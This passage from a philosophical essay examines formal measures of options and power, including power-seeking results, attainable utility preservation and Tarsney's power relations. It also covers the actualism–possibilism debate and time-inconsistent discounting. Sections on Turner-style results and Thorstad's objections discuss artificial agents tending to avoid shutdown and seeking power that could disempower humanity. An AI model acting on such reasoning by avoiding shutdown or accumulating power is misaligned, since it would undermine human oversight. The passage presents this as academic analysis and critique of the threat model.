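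"Most" here means most relabellings, or ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three states. In four of them the 3 is in the room, so entering the room is best in two-thirds of the cases.

### Penalties for changing what can be done

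The same kind of measure can also count against an act. Attainable utility preservation, another proposal by Turner and others, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In a simple version, the score of act $a$ is

$$u(a) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, V_i(a) - V_i(\text{nothing}) \,\big|$$

where $V_i(a)$ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal $i$ after the act, $V_i(\text{nothing})$ is how well it could do so after doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

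A robot breaking a vase that stands on its shortest path is a stock example of an unwanted side effect. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 and destroys the vase, while a detour is worth 8 and changes nothing. One of two auxiliary goals is to display the vase, which the robot could achieve to degree 6 if the vase were intact and 0 if it were broken. The other goal is unaffected by the vase. The direct route therefore causes an average change of 3 across the two goals. With $\lambda = 1$, it scores $10 - 3 = 7$, so the robot takes the detour, which scores 8. The robot would take the direct route if $\lambda$ were below 2/3.

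The formula uses absolute changes, so it penalises gains as well as losses. If picking up a master key would improve the robot's ability to achieve both auxiliary goals by 4, an empowerment maximiser would probably pick it up, but this robot would leave it unless the key was worth more than $4\lambda$ to its task. So a rule can give great weight to later options without favouring actions that keep more of them open.

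The penalty makes sense for someone who suspects that $u$ is incomplete. If $u$ had included the vase's value of 3 to its owner, the direct route would have been worth 7, and full maximisation would have led to the detour even without a penalty. The auxiliary goals stand in for values that the designer left out of $u$, so the method works only as well as those goals represent the missing values.

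Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that several methods of this type consider only the agent's own future abilities. In their alternative, the agent's final reward includes what others can expect to achieve after it finishes:

$$\alpha_1\, r + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the agent's own reward for its last step, $s'$ is the state it leaves behind, each $V$ is a possible measure of how well others would do from there, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weights. The experiments use a grid world modelled on Minecraft, in which agents collect tools and materials and take them to a factory. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. As the coefficients varied, the agent's behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless.

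Suppose putting the key back where others can reach it lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the reward others can expect from 5 to 20. With $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ at 1, the agent returns the key if $\alpha_2$ is above 1/15. This is close to ordinary maximisation with other people's interests included among the consequences. However, an agent that expects to leave others badly off can put off that loss forever by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent won't do this if every step lowers its total reward, it doesn't discount the future, and it has some way of finishing for certain.

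### Tarsney's four power relations

Each of these measures gives every state a number. Tarsney instead compares subtrees of a decision tree, and asks when one gives more power than another in a sense that matters to agents with unknown goals. The set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ contains the lotteries that plans in subtree $t$ can produce, including plans that randomise. More power means a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can have four meanings.

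| Relation | $t_i$ gives more power than $t_j$ if | How likely a random agent is to choose $t_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ contains all of $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ and more | More likely than $t_j$ |
| Interiority | $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ lies wholly inside $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$, away from its edges | Certain |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after swapping the names of some outcomes | At least as likely as $t_j$ |
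| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after such a swap | More likely than $t_j$ |

The last column gives Propositions 1 to 4. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, picks at random when indifferent, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how probable a utility function is. Second, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero. Third, the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally.

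The proof of Proposition 1 has two steps. First, adding lotteries to a set can't lower the best expected utility in it, so no agent has a reason to prefer the smaller set. Second, for any lottery that is only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller one. This follows from a theorem in geometry that a flat surface can always separate a point from a closed convex set that doesn't contain it. Utility functions close to that one give the same ranking, so a random agent has some chance of strictly preferring the larger set.

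For example, suppose one subtree offers two outcomes and another offers the same two plus one more. Ignoring ties, one third of random agents like the extra outcome best and choose the larger subtree. The others, whose favourite is in both subtrees, are indifferent between them and split evenly, so two-thirds of all agents choose the larger one.

Proposition 2 is stronger because the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, so the larger set contains every lottery close to the agent's favourite in the smaller set. One of these lotteries is better for her because it moves a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. For example, if $t_j$ offers only an equal chance of each of three outcomes, while $t_i$ also lets her shift 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other, then everyone who isn't indifferent among all three outcomes prefers $t_i$.

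Swapping the names of outcomes makes more subtrees comparable but weakens the results. Suppose going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes 1, 2 and 3, while going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if she prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if she prefers 2 to 1. The two preferences are equally likely, so she is no more likely to go down than up.

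Permuted interiority restores the advantage. Tarsney proves this by considering agents who would be indifferent between the weaker subtree and its renamed copy. Since the copy lies inside $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$, these agents strictly prefer $t_i$, and so do agents with nearly the same utilities. That is enough for more agents to prefer $t_i$ than $t_j$, though some still prefer $t_j$. For example, $t_j$ might be a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of outcome 1 and 10 per cent each of the others, while $t_i$ offers any lottery that gives outcome 2 at least 70 per cent. Someone who wants only outcome 1 then has an 80 per cent chance of it under $t_j$ and at most 30 per cent under $t_i$.

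### Why no complete ranking predicts choice

All four relations leave many pairs of subtrees unranked. Proposition 5 shows that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of every pair can guarantee, for every distribution an agent's utilities might come from, that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the lower-ranked one.

Tarsney's proof uses two kinds of control over $n$ outcomes. In one subtree, the agent can remove any one outcome and face an even lottery over the rest. In the other, she can raise the probability of one outcome to $3/(n+2)$, leaving $1/(n+2)$ for each of the others. With three outcomes, removing one gives a 50–50 lottery between the two she keeps, and boosting one gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

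An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 is easy to please. Removing the bad outcome gives her 1 for certain, whereas boosting a good one gives her an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. If her utilities are instead 1, 0 and 0, she is hard to please, and boosting the good outcome is better than removing a bad one, by 3/5 to 1/2. More generally, if the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$, removing the worst gives an expected utility of $(1+m)/2$ and boosting the best gives $(3+m)/5$, so removal is better if $m$ is above 1/3.

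So nearly all agents would choose removal in a population of easily pleased agents, and boosting in a population of the others. Neither population favours any particular outcome. Both break the condition that no region of utility functions has probability zero, but mixing in a tiny chance of every other utility function fixes this without changing what most agents choose. Any complete ranking must place one subtree at least as high as the other, so it fails for one of the populations.

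All numerical measures of options have this problem. Tarsney considers one that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give each set. The table compares that measure, empowerment and the average on which POWER is based.

| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with utilities 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Expected utility with utilities 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
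| Average highest probability over sets of outcomes | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Average best expected utility, with independent uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.6 |

All three measures favour removal, which is the wrong choice for an agent who wants only one thing. Only the average over goals can be adjusted. If it covers only agents with utilities 1, 0 and 0 in some order, boosting scores 0.6 and removal 0.5. But this adjustment requires information about goals, which an options rule was supposed not to need.

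Rankings are more informative when an action leaves almost every outcome open. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected utility maximiser can do better, and an agent with nearly absolute power can do nearly as well. The eight states under act B fell far short of this because they did not include the outcome worth 10. If they had, empowerment and full maximisation would have given the same ranking.

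### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, suspects that results of this kind are true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is useful to have, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his first two propositions are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents may accept sacrifices or risks to gain more power. In the earlier example, an agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 gets 0.33 from $t_j$ and 0.43 from $t_i$, so she would accept up to a 23 per cent risk of an outcome worth 0 for a chance to reach $t_i$. With utilities 1, 1 and 0, she would accept only up to 13 per cent. Tarsney's reply answers the charge that the results are empty, but the risk an agent would accept for more power still depends on her goal.

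Gallow also distinguishes between the value of having something and the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help with most people's ends, but few people try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. Thorstad makes a similar distinction in this paper and in the earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. He therefore thinks that theorems about the usefulness of power fall well short of showing that artificial agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Tarsney's framework can accommodate the distinction, since it can compare a plan to gain power with other plans while counting everything the agent gives up. But then the set of lotteries that the plan leads to seldom includes everything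 given up, and Tarsney agrees that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's real alternatives.

Larger menus can have drawbacks. Gallow mentions the effort of deliberating and the resentment of people with fewer options. If choosing a dish from a long menu takes effort, getting it that way is a different outcome from getting the same dish from a short menu. With such differences included, the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one. Gallow prefers to describe outcomes in enough detail that no two acts could ever lead to the same one. One act's set of possible outcomes then never contains another's, so only a relation that allows outcomes to be renamed could rank them.

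Gallow still finds some bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and her desires for the five are drawn independently from the same distribution. Today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so the chance that she waits is 80 per cent. But this bias towards acts that could lead to more choices can favour dangerous ones. Gallow imagines a game in which a player can stop and live, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing makes more choices possible, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop, although three rounds carry a 42 per cent risk of death.

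Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues with a case called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. In one state it counts one sheep, in another two, and so on. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the best state is in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve relabellings. By the reasoning that led agents to avoid shutdown, most of them should now choose Dreamland, which hardly differs from shutdown. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all ten states alike. Dreamland would then count as one place out of three again, but the result would depend on which differences the agent cares about. Near-duplicates, such as a red car and a blue one, caused similar trouble for counting options as a measure of freedom.

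Thorstad also objects that facts about relabelled goals reveal little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery. But upbringing and learning do not assign values at random, so it does not follow that he could easily have had that function, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes does not make him more likely to commit one.

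These two objections apply to Tarsney's third and fourth propositions, which rely on treating outcomes symmetrically, but not to the second. Its proof requires only that the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes, so it holds for both the person helping the old lady and a robber. Tarsney concedes that he has given no reason to think that actual agents' goals are anything like random. His symmetry condition represents ignorance about an agent's goals, and someone who knows what the agent wants can calculate without it.

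### Options rules for agents who cannot calculate everything

An agent might still get better consequences by following an options rule than by trying to calculate them. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people say yes at once, without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people use being prepared as a proxy. Pain works similarly, since an animal can move away from fire without working out how burns would affect its chances of survival.

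An agent should use such a proxy if the effort it saves outweighs the expected loss from its errors. Suppose a full calculation takes 1 unit of effort per decision and always finds the best act. A rule of thumb takes 0.1 units but picks a worse act 10 per cent of the time, losing an average of 5 units each time. The rule's effort and expected loss then total 0.6 units per decision, so the agent should use it. If it picked a worse act 20 per cent of the time, the total would be 1.1 units and she should calculate.

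An options rule makes few errors if the agent cannot yet tell what the outcomes are worth but will find out before choosing among them. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, independently of the others. The best of eight outcomes has an expected value of about 8.9, against 5 for a single outcome, so the agent should keep the eight open. If she will never learn the values, or if the eight are near-duplicates with the same value, they are worth no more to her than one. If she already knows that the single outcome is worth 10, she should choose it. A sensible agent would evaluate the outcomes she can and use the number of options only as a rough estimate of the value of the rest.

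Exact empowerment is a poor candidate for a rule that takes little computation. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that an agent can compute it knowing only its local surroundings. But *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" and notes that, in practice, true empowerment is often an ideal to approximate. The rules people might actually follow are cruder, such as keeping some savings and staying healthy.

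Salge and colleagues also suggest that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they don't claim to have conclusive evidence for this. Even if they are right, this tendency would have evolved because it helped organisms survive and reproduce, and it need not help a person achieve what she values. Maximising empowerment also gives an agent no reason to explore, so an agent with high empowerment might know little about its environment and never find an outcome better than any it knows.

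An agent may not need to pursue options as a separate goal. *Active Inference* studies an agent that minimises free energy, a quantity that falls as the agent's beliefs fit its observations better. As this agent explored, it came to believe that it had more control over its environment, although nobody had told it to seek control. Agents in this model gain options as a by-product of learning about the world. The evidence is limited because it measures only how much control the agent believes it has, and that belief can be wrong. For example, someone who thinks a locked door is open has fewer options than she believes.

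## Whether to count the choices one could make or the choices one will make

An agent can be right about which options she will have and still expect to choose badly among them. Cohen and Timmerman assign values to the outcomes in the wedding case described earlier. Alice has been invited to her ex-partner's wedding, and the two once promised to attend each other's weddings. Accepting and staying sober is worth 20, accepting and getting drunk is worth −20, and declining and working on a research paper that evening is worth 15. Alice could stay sober with little sacrifice, but if she accepts, she will freely get drunk, whatever she resolves beforehand.

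*Possibilists* think Alice ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do. *Actualists* think she ought to decline, because accepting would lead to −20 and declining would lead to 15. Both can be consequentialists, and they agree about how good each outcome is.

In a decision tree, possibilists give the choice at the wedding the value of its best branch, while actualists give it the value of the branch Alice would take. The proof that full maximisation already counts later options assumes the agent will choose well later, so Alice cannot use it to decide between these two values.

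If she has probability $p$ of staying sober, the expected value of accepting is 20p − 20(1 − p), or 40p − 20. This is more than 15 only when $p$ is above 0.875. By this calculation, she should decline even if she is 85 per cent sure of staying sober. A possibilist would say she should accept, because she is able to stay sober.

### A contradiction in utilitarianism

The dispute grew out of an argument by Hector-Neri Castañeda in 1968 that utilitarianism is incoherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, he relied on two principles:

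- If someone ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B.
- Someone ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative.

Suppose the best thing a teacher can do is to open the window and shut the door. By the utilitarian principle he ought to do both, so he ought to do each. But then each act has to be better than the other, which is impossible.

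Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed giving each act a time and comparing it only with other acts the agent could do at that time.

Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that adding times does not remove the contradiction. In his example, the best thing Tom can do is drive to campus and teach his classes, and the next best is to lend his car to two people for a date. But if he drove to campus, he would skip his classes, which is the worst outcome. Driving to campus is part of the best pair of acts, so he ought to do it. Yet driving would turn out worse than lending the car, so by the utilitarian principle it is not what he ought to do. Bergström's reply does not help, because Tom cannot both drive the car to campus and lend it.

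Possibilists change the utilitarian principle to judge a single act by whether it belongs to the best course of action open to the agent over the rest of her life. Prawitz and Westphal were the first to defend such a view. Actualists instead hold that an act's value depends on what the agent would go on to do. Holly Goldman (now Holly M. Smith) and Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed the first versions of actualism in 1976.

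Goldman's 1978 paper contains the original version of what became the standard example. Professor Procrastinate can agree to comment on a student's job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. But if she agreed, she would not write the comments, and the student would get no job.

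Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) concluded that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but that she ought not to agree. They therefore rejected the principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. They denied that this leaves her in a dilemma, because if she did agree and write the comments, agreeing would not lead to disaster and she would have had no obligation to decline. This argument shows that she can avoid doing wrong, but not how she should answer the student.

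Jackson and Pargetter's view also depends heavily on how one divides up the options. Suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. Going to work would be best and killing someone would be worst, but he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", then on their view he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. They can add that he ought to go to work when the options include all three actions.

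### Recommending a disaster

Possibilism is appealing for its simple rule that people ought to do the best they can. It also preserves the inference from "she ought to accept and stay sober" to "she ought to accept", and it doesn't excuse people from an obligation because they expect to behave badly.

The hardest objection to possibilism is that, under this view, doing what one ought to do can lead to the worst outcome. Cohen and Timmerman imagine that if Alice drinks at the wedding, she will drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists still hold that she ought to accept the invitation, however bad the result would be.

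Possibilists usually reply by distinguishing two obligations. Alice has an unconditional obligation to accept and stay sober, and a conditional obligation to decline if she would get drunk. This distinction is reasonable, but Alice already knows that she would get drunk. If the conditional obligation should guide her, then in practice she should decline, as actualists recommend.

A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but thinks the best advice can be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. This explains how a friend could be justified in giving false advice. It is less helpful to Procrastinate when she asks herself what to do, since she would have to follow advice she believes is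 false.

Possibilism also undervalues precautions, because removing a bad option cannot improve an agent's best plan. Suppose Alice could arrange for the bar to serve her only water, at a loss of 2. She would then get 18 by accepting, which is better than 15, but a strict possibilist has to regard the precaution as a pointless loss of 2.

Possibilists cannot require a precaution even when it has no overall downside. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer. The two courses are equally good, but he will give only if he reads Singer first. Possibilists permit him to play video games, even though he will then spend the money on more games, while actualists require him to read Singer.

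### Excusing an agent's own vices

Actualism is attractive because an agent who follows it gets the best result that her present choice would actually produce. The hardest objection is that a person can escape an obligation by being the sort of person who would not meet it. Under actualism, Alice need not keep her promise to attend, because she would behave badly if she went, but someone with better self-control would have to go.

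The problem is worse in more extreme cases. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) adapts a case from Michael Zimmerman in which Tammy has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will catch it again later and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. Actualists have to say that she ought to torture it now, even though she could let it go and never torture it at all. It also seems to follow that she is blameless if she tortures it now to avoid doing something worse, since people normally deserve no blame for doing what they ought to do for the right reasons.

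Timmerman and Swenson suggest that actualists could trace the blame to earlier choices. For example, someone who takes a drug to forget a promise may deserve blame for breaking it, even if breaking it seems permissible to her by then. If Tammy became cruel through her own past choices, she could deserve blame for the torture in the same way. This reply does not cover a person who had no chance to develop a better character, and they admit that some counterintuitive verdicts remain. But it separates two questions that the objection treats as one. Because of Tammy's bad character, her act could be the least bad one available, yet she could be no less to blame for having so few good prospects.

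Tracing does not solve another problem. Suppose Tammy could decide now never to torture the cat, and would keep to that decision if she made it. It would then be absurd to tell her to torture it for five minutes merely because she won't make that decision.

### Counting what one can secure now

*Securitists* respond to this difficulty by taking as given only the later acts that the agent cannot now control. A course of action is securable if she can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. Securitists hold that she ought to choose the best securable course.

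Goldman moved to this view because of a case involving acts done at the same time. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. The best thing she can do is neither change lanes nor accelerate. The second best is to do both, and the third best is to change lanes without accelerating. The worst is to accelerate without changing lanes, because she would hit the truck. Jones is in fact going to change lanes without accelerating, and she would not accelerate if she stayed in her lane either.

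If we hold fixed that Jones won't accelerate, she should stay in lane, but if we hold fixed that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the back of the truck. Goldman concluded that an agent should not treat anything she is now choosing as given, and should instead compare complete descriptions of what she could do at that moment. Jones should therefore neither change lanes nor accelerate.

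*Hybridists* keep both of the original answers but apply them to different kinds of "ought". On Cohen and Timmerman's version, Alice has a moral obligation to follow the best course open to her over her life, as possibilists think. She also practically ought to take the least bad course now under her control. In the original case she morally ought to accept but practically ought to decline. Timmerman and Cohen explain in *Actualism and possibilism* that following the practical "ought" means doing something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

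Suppose instead that a sincere resolution today would keep Alice sober on the night, but that if she accepted, she would not make the resolution and would get drunk. The four views then compare as follows, where "simple actualism" is the version that does not consider what she can control now.

| View | No resolution today would last | A resolution today would last, but she wouldn't make one |
|---|---|---|
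| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept, and resolve to stay sober |
| Hybridism | Morally accept, practically decline | Accept, and resolve to stay sober |

Securitism gives a better answer than simple actualism in the changed case, because Alice has no good reason to treat her present lack of resolve as fixed. But in the original case, it still excuses her from going because of how she would behave. Hybridism can explain why she would owe her ex-partner an apology for staying away, but it agrees with securitism about which act she should choose in both versions. Hybridism's extra obligation affects how we should judge Alice, and perhaps what she should regret.

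### Obligations that are sure to be reversed

Cohen and Timmerman think that actualism and securitism have a further flaw, which Jacob Ross called the nonratifiability problem. Suppose that if Alice declines, she will spend the evening playing video games (worth 5) instead of working (worth 15), whatever she resolves today. The best course she can secure today is to decline and play, because 5 is more than −20. Some securitists judge whole courses of action and hold that an agent ought to do every part of the best one. On their view, Alice is obligated today to play video games that evening. But when the evening comes, she will be able to secure working, so she will be obligated to work. Her obligation is certain to change in this way even if she does everything she ought to do in the meantime.

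Cohen and Timmerman argue that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose Alice is fully rational today and knows how her obligations will change. They argue that a fully rational person cannot decide to do something later if she knows that, whatever happens, she will then have decisive reason not to do it. So Alice cannot decide today to decline and play. If people only ever ought to do what they can do, it is false that she ought to decide this. That leaves the question of what she should decide instead.

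Securitists could say that she ought to decide to decline and work, but she would not carry out that decision. They could say that she has no obligation today, which Cohen and Timmerman find implausible. Or they could say that she ought to decline and go home. Today's obligation would then not cover the rest of the evening. Cohen and Timmerman object that the value of going home depends on what she would do there. If playing video games were worth −100, securitists would tell her to go to the wedding and get drunk.

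That objection is not convincing. A later event can affect the value of an act without being part of what the agent ought to do. Whether someone should take an umbrella depends on whether it will rain, but she has no obligation to make it rain. When Alice answers the invitation, she can likewise treat her evening at home as something to predict. The tunnel case shows that she should consider together everything she does at one time, but it doesn't show that today's obligation includes next week's acts.

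At least two forms of actualism and securitism seem to escape the problem, although Cohen and Timmerman also claim that every form has it. Goldman's 1976 rule, as the encyclopedia states it, is to pick the act available now that would turn out best, then do the same for the acts that could follow it, and so on. Alice should decline, because 5 is more than −20, and after declining she should work, because 15 is more than 5. The rule's instruction for the evening is the same today as it will be on the night, although she won't follow it.

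Ross designed his rule to avoid the problem. At each time, it requires the agent to do what belongs to her best securable course, but only if her doing it doesn't depend on intentions she will form later. Whether Alice plays video games depends on what she intends that evening, so the rule gives her no obligation today to play. Cohen and Timmerman's chapter treats the rule's condition as met in her case, but their encyclopedia entry treats it as unmet in a parallel case, which seems the better reading.

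The problem is therefore serious for securitists who derive an agent's later obligations from the best life she can secure now. The advice to decline does not depend on that derivation, so the problem does not affect it.

### When there is no fact about what one would do

Almost everyone in this debate assumes there is a fact about what Alice would freely do at the wedding. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman argue that there cannot be one. They think that to act freely is to settle a question that was open until then. If it were already true today that Alice would get drunk, she would have nothing left to settle. Beforehand, there is only a probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that she will get drunk. On their view, she ought to choose whichever of the free acts she could perform first has the highest expected value.

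This view takes account of what is at stake. Suppose Alice has an even chance of staying sober, so accepting has an expected value of 0. She should decline if declining is worth 15, but accept if declining would hurt her ex-partner so badly that it is worth −15. A possibilist would tell her to accept in both cases. An actualist who thinks she would get drunk would tell her to decline in both, since even −15 is better than −20. The probabilist's answers seem more sensible than the possibilist's or the actualist's.

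Cohen and Timmerman rely on a demanding metaphysics, in which free will requires determinism to be false and the future not to exist yet. But the sensible answers don't depend on these assumptions. Someone who believes there is a fact about what she would do can still be unsure what it is, and can use her own probabilities in the same calculation.

Probabilism also doesn't remove the worry that a worse character reduces a person's obligations. Cohen and Timmerman reply that if Alice has no chance of staying sober, she cannot do so and therefore has no obligation to. But if she has a 10 per cent chance, she can stay sober. Probabilism still implies that she ought to decline in the original case, while someone with a 90 per cent chance ought to accept.

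### Predicting one's own conduct

Perhaps Alice should not make predictions about herself at all. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White describes a man who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The man explains that he is only forecasting this, not defending it. He seems to treat his own choice as if it were someone else's.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person deciding between two options gains nothing from estimating how likely she is to choose each. If you are wondering whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to do either. White accepts this but points out that it applies only to the choice a person is making now. Alice is deciding how to answer an invitation, and her prediction is about a different choice.

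Berislav Marušić objects more broadly that someone who predicts what she will do, when it is up to her, treats it as if it were not up to her and so evades responsibility. White discusses a person who wants to phone his mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel, and so considers sending an email instead. By predicting his cruelty, he admits that he cannot rule it out by deciding now, but he does not deny that he would be responsible for it if he phoned. White's distinction seems right, and it applies equally to Alice.

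But White doesn't think people should treat predictions about themselves like any other evidence when making decisions. Suppose Pierre's friend has told him a secret, and Pierre expects to give it away eventually. Keeping it for good is worth 10, telling it later is worth 0, and telling it now is worth 2, because the gossip would make him popular. If he has a 10 per cent chance of keeping it, waiting has an expected value of 1, so he maximises expected value by telling it now. White thinks Pierre would only be giving in to temptation, as would a man who eats a pizza against his doctor's advice because he expects to abandon his diet anyway.

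White explains that Pierre has already found his reason for telling the secret too weak to justify betraying his friend, and his prediction gives him no new reason to tell it. The person who sends an email, by contrast, is trying to limit the harm that his own bad temper would do. White therefore proposes the constraint that people may not use their expected failings as an opportunity to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better people. On this account, Alice may decline in order to spare the wedding guests, but not just because she would like an evening for her research, if her promise already outweighed that.

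This constraint can select a different act from expected value maximisation, even when both use the same probabilities for later choices. Its drawback is that if Pierre is right about himself, he will probably betray his friend anyway, and by waiting he loses the benefit of telling now. A consequentialist could accept White's criticism of Pierre's character and still conclude that telling now is the better act. To reject that conclusion, White has to claim that some benefits should not count in Pierre's decision, and he cannot justify that claim with a theory based only on the value of outcomes.

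### What is under present control

The choice between these views depends on what kind of ability an agent needs for a course of action to count as one of her options. Goldman considered two accounts of this ability. On the first, Alice is able to attend the wedding and stay sober if she can accept now and will be able to stay sober once she has accepted. On the second, she is able to do so only if wanting to do it now would lead her to do it. In the original case, she is able to do it on the first account but not on the second.

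Actualists and possibilists can agree about all of this, but they disagree about which ability matters. Goldman gave up the first account because an agent can't make practical use of advice to follow a plan that none of her present intentions would lead her to complete. Zimmerman also appeals to control, in his case to defend possibilism. He thinks Alice's control over whether she stays sober is not reduced by the fact that she won't use it.

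Even securitists need to say how much present influence counts. Douglas Portmore considers a man who can ensure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner at six, but only by acquiring the irrational belief that his life depends on it. Portmore denies that the man is obligated to eat the dinner, because he could secure it only through an attitude he should not have. Conversely, someone can secure a doctorate now even though she cannot yet intend every step, such as writing about ideas she hasn't studied.

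If Alice's drinking at the wedding would be compulsive, even possibilists could advise her to decline, because she could not stay sober. If a resolution today would keep her sober, securitists join possibilists in advising her to accept. They disagree about acts she will be free to do later but cannot secure now. Resolving this would require an account of agency that explains whether the control Alice will have at the wedding already counts as hers when she answers the invitation. The account would also have to cover later selves with different preferences and explain whether adopting a plan can extend an agent's control.

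## Agents whose preferences will change

Alice thinks today that staying sober would be best, and she could still think so while drinking. Other people depart from their plans because they now rank the outcomes differently. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this can happen just because time passes, even to someone who learns nothing new and whose tastes are otherwise stable.

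### Discounting and broken plans

Strotz considers a person deciding how to spread her consumption over time. She values a plan by multiplying the value of what she consumes at each date by a weight that depends on how far away the date is, then adding up the results. A weight that depended only on the calendar date would stay the same as time passes. If Strotz looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that reason is equally strong in March and in August. But if he cares less about the champagne because it is months away, he will care more as the day approaches.

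Let $\lambda(d)$ be the weight on something $d$ days away. Seen from today, day $t+1$ counts for $\lambda(t+1)/\lambda(t)$ times as much as day $t$. When day $t$ arrives, the ratio will be $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$. The person will keep to her plan if the two ratios are equal for every $t$, which means that each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor $k$:

$$\lambda(t) = k^t$$

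This is exponential discounting. With any other weights, she will generally want to revise her plan later. Strotz shows that the result also holds when the value of consumption at one date depends on consumption at other dates, provided that the passage of time changes only the weights.

For example, suppose a sailor has 84 litres of water for three days, and the value of a day's water is the logarithm of the amount. Her best plan is to divide the water among the days in proportion to their weights.

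| Weights on today, tomorrow and the day after | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, ¼: plan made on day 1 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 1, ½, ¼: plan made on day 2 | already drunk | 24 | 12 |
| 1, ½, ½: plan made on day 1 | 42 | 21 | 21 |
| 1, ½, ½: plan made on day 2 | already drunk | 28 | 14 |

With the first set of weights, she confirms her plan on day 2. With the second set, she plans equal rations for the last two days, but then drinks twice as much on day 2 as she leaves for day 3.

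The second pattern is roughly how people seem to discount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychology experiments suggest that animals, including humans, often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

### Six tomorrow or ten the day after

Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias". In a simple version, an agent halves the value of every reward she has to wait for, however long the wait. Suppose she can have a reward worth 6 tomorrow or one worth 10 the day after.

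| When she compares them | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 5 | Waiting for the 10 |
| Tomorrow | 6 | 5 | Taking the 6 |

A naive agent plans to wait for the later reward, and is surprised tomorrow when she takes the reward of 6 instead. A sophisticated agent knows today that she will take the 6, so she values the choice between the two rewards at 3.

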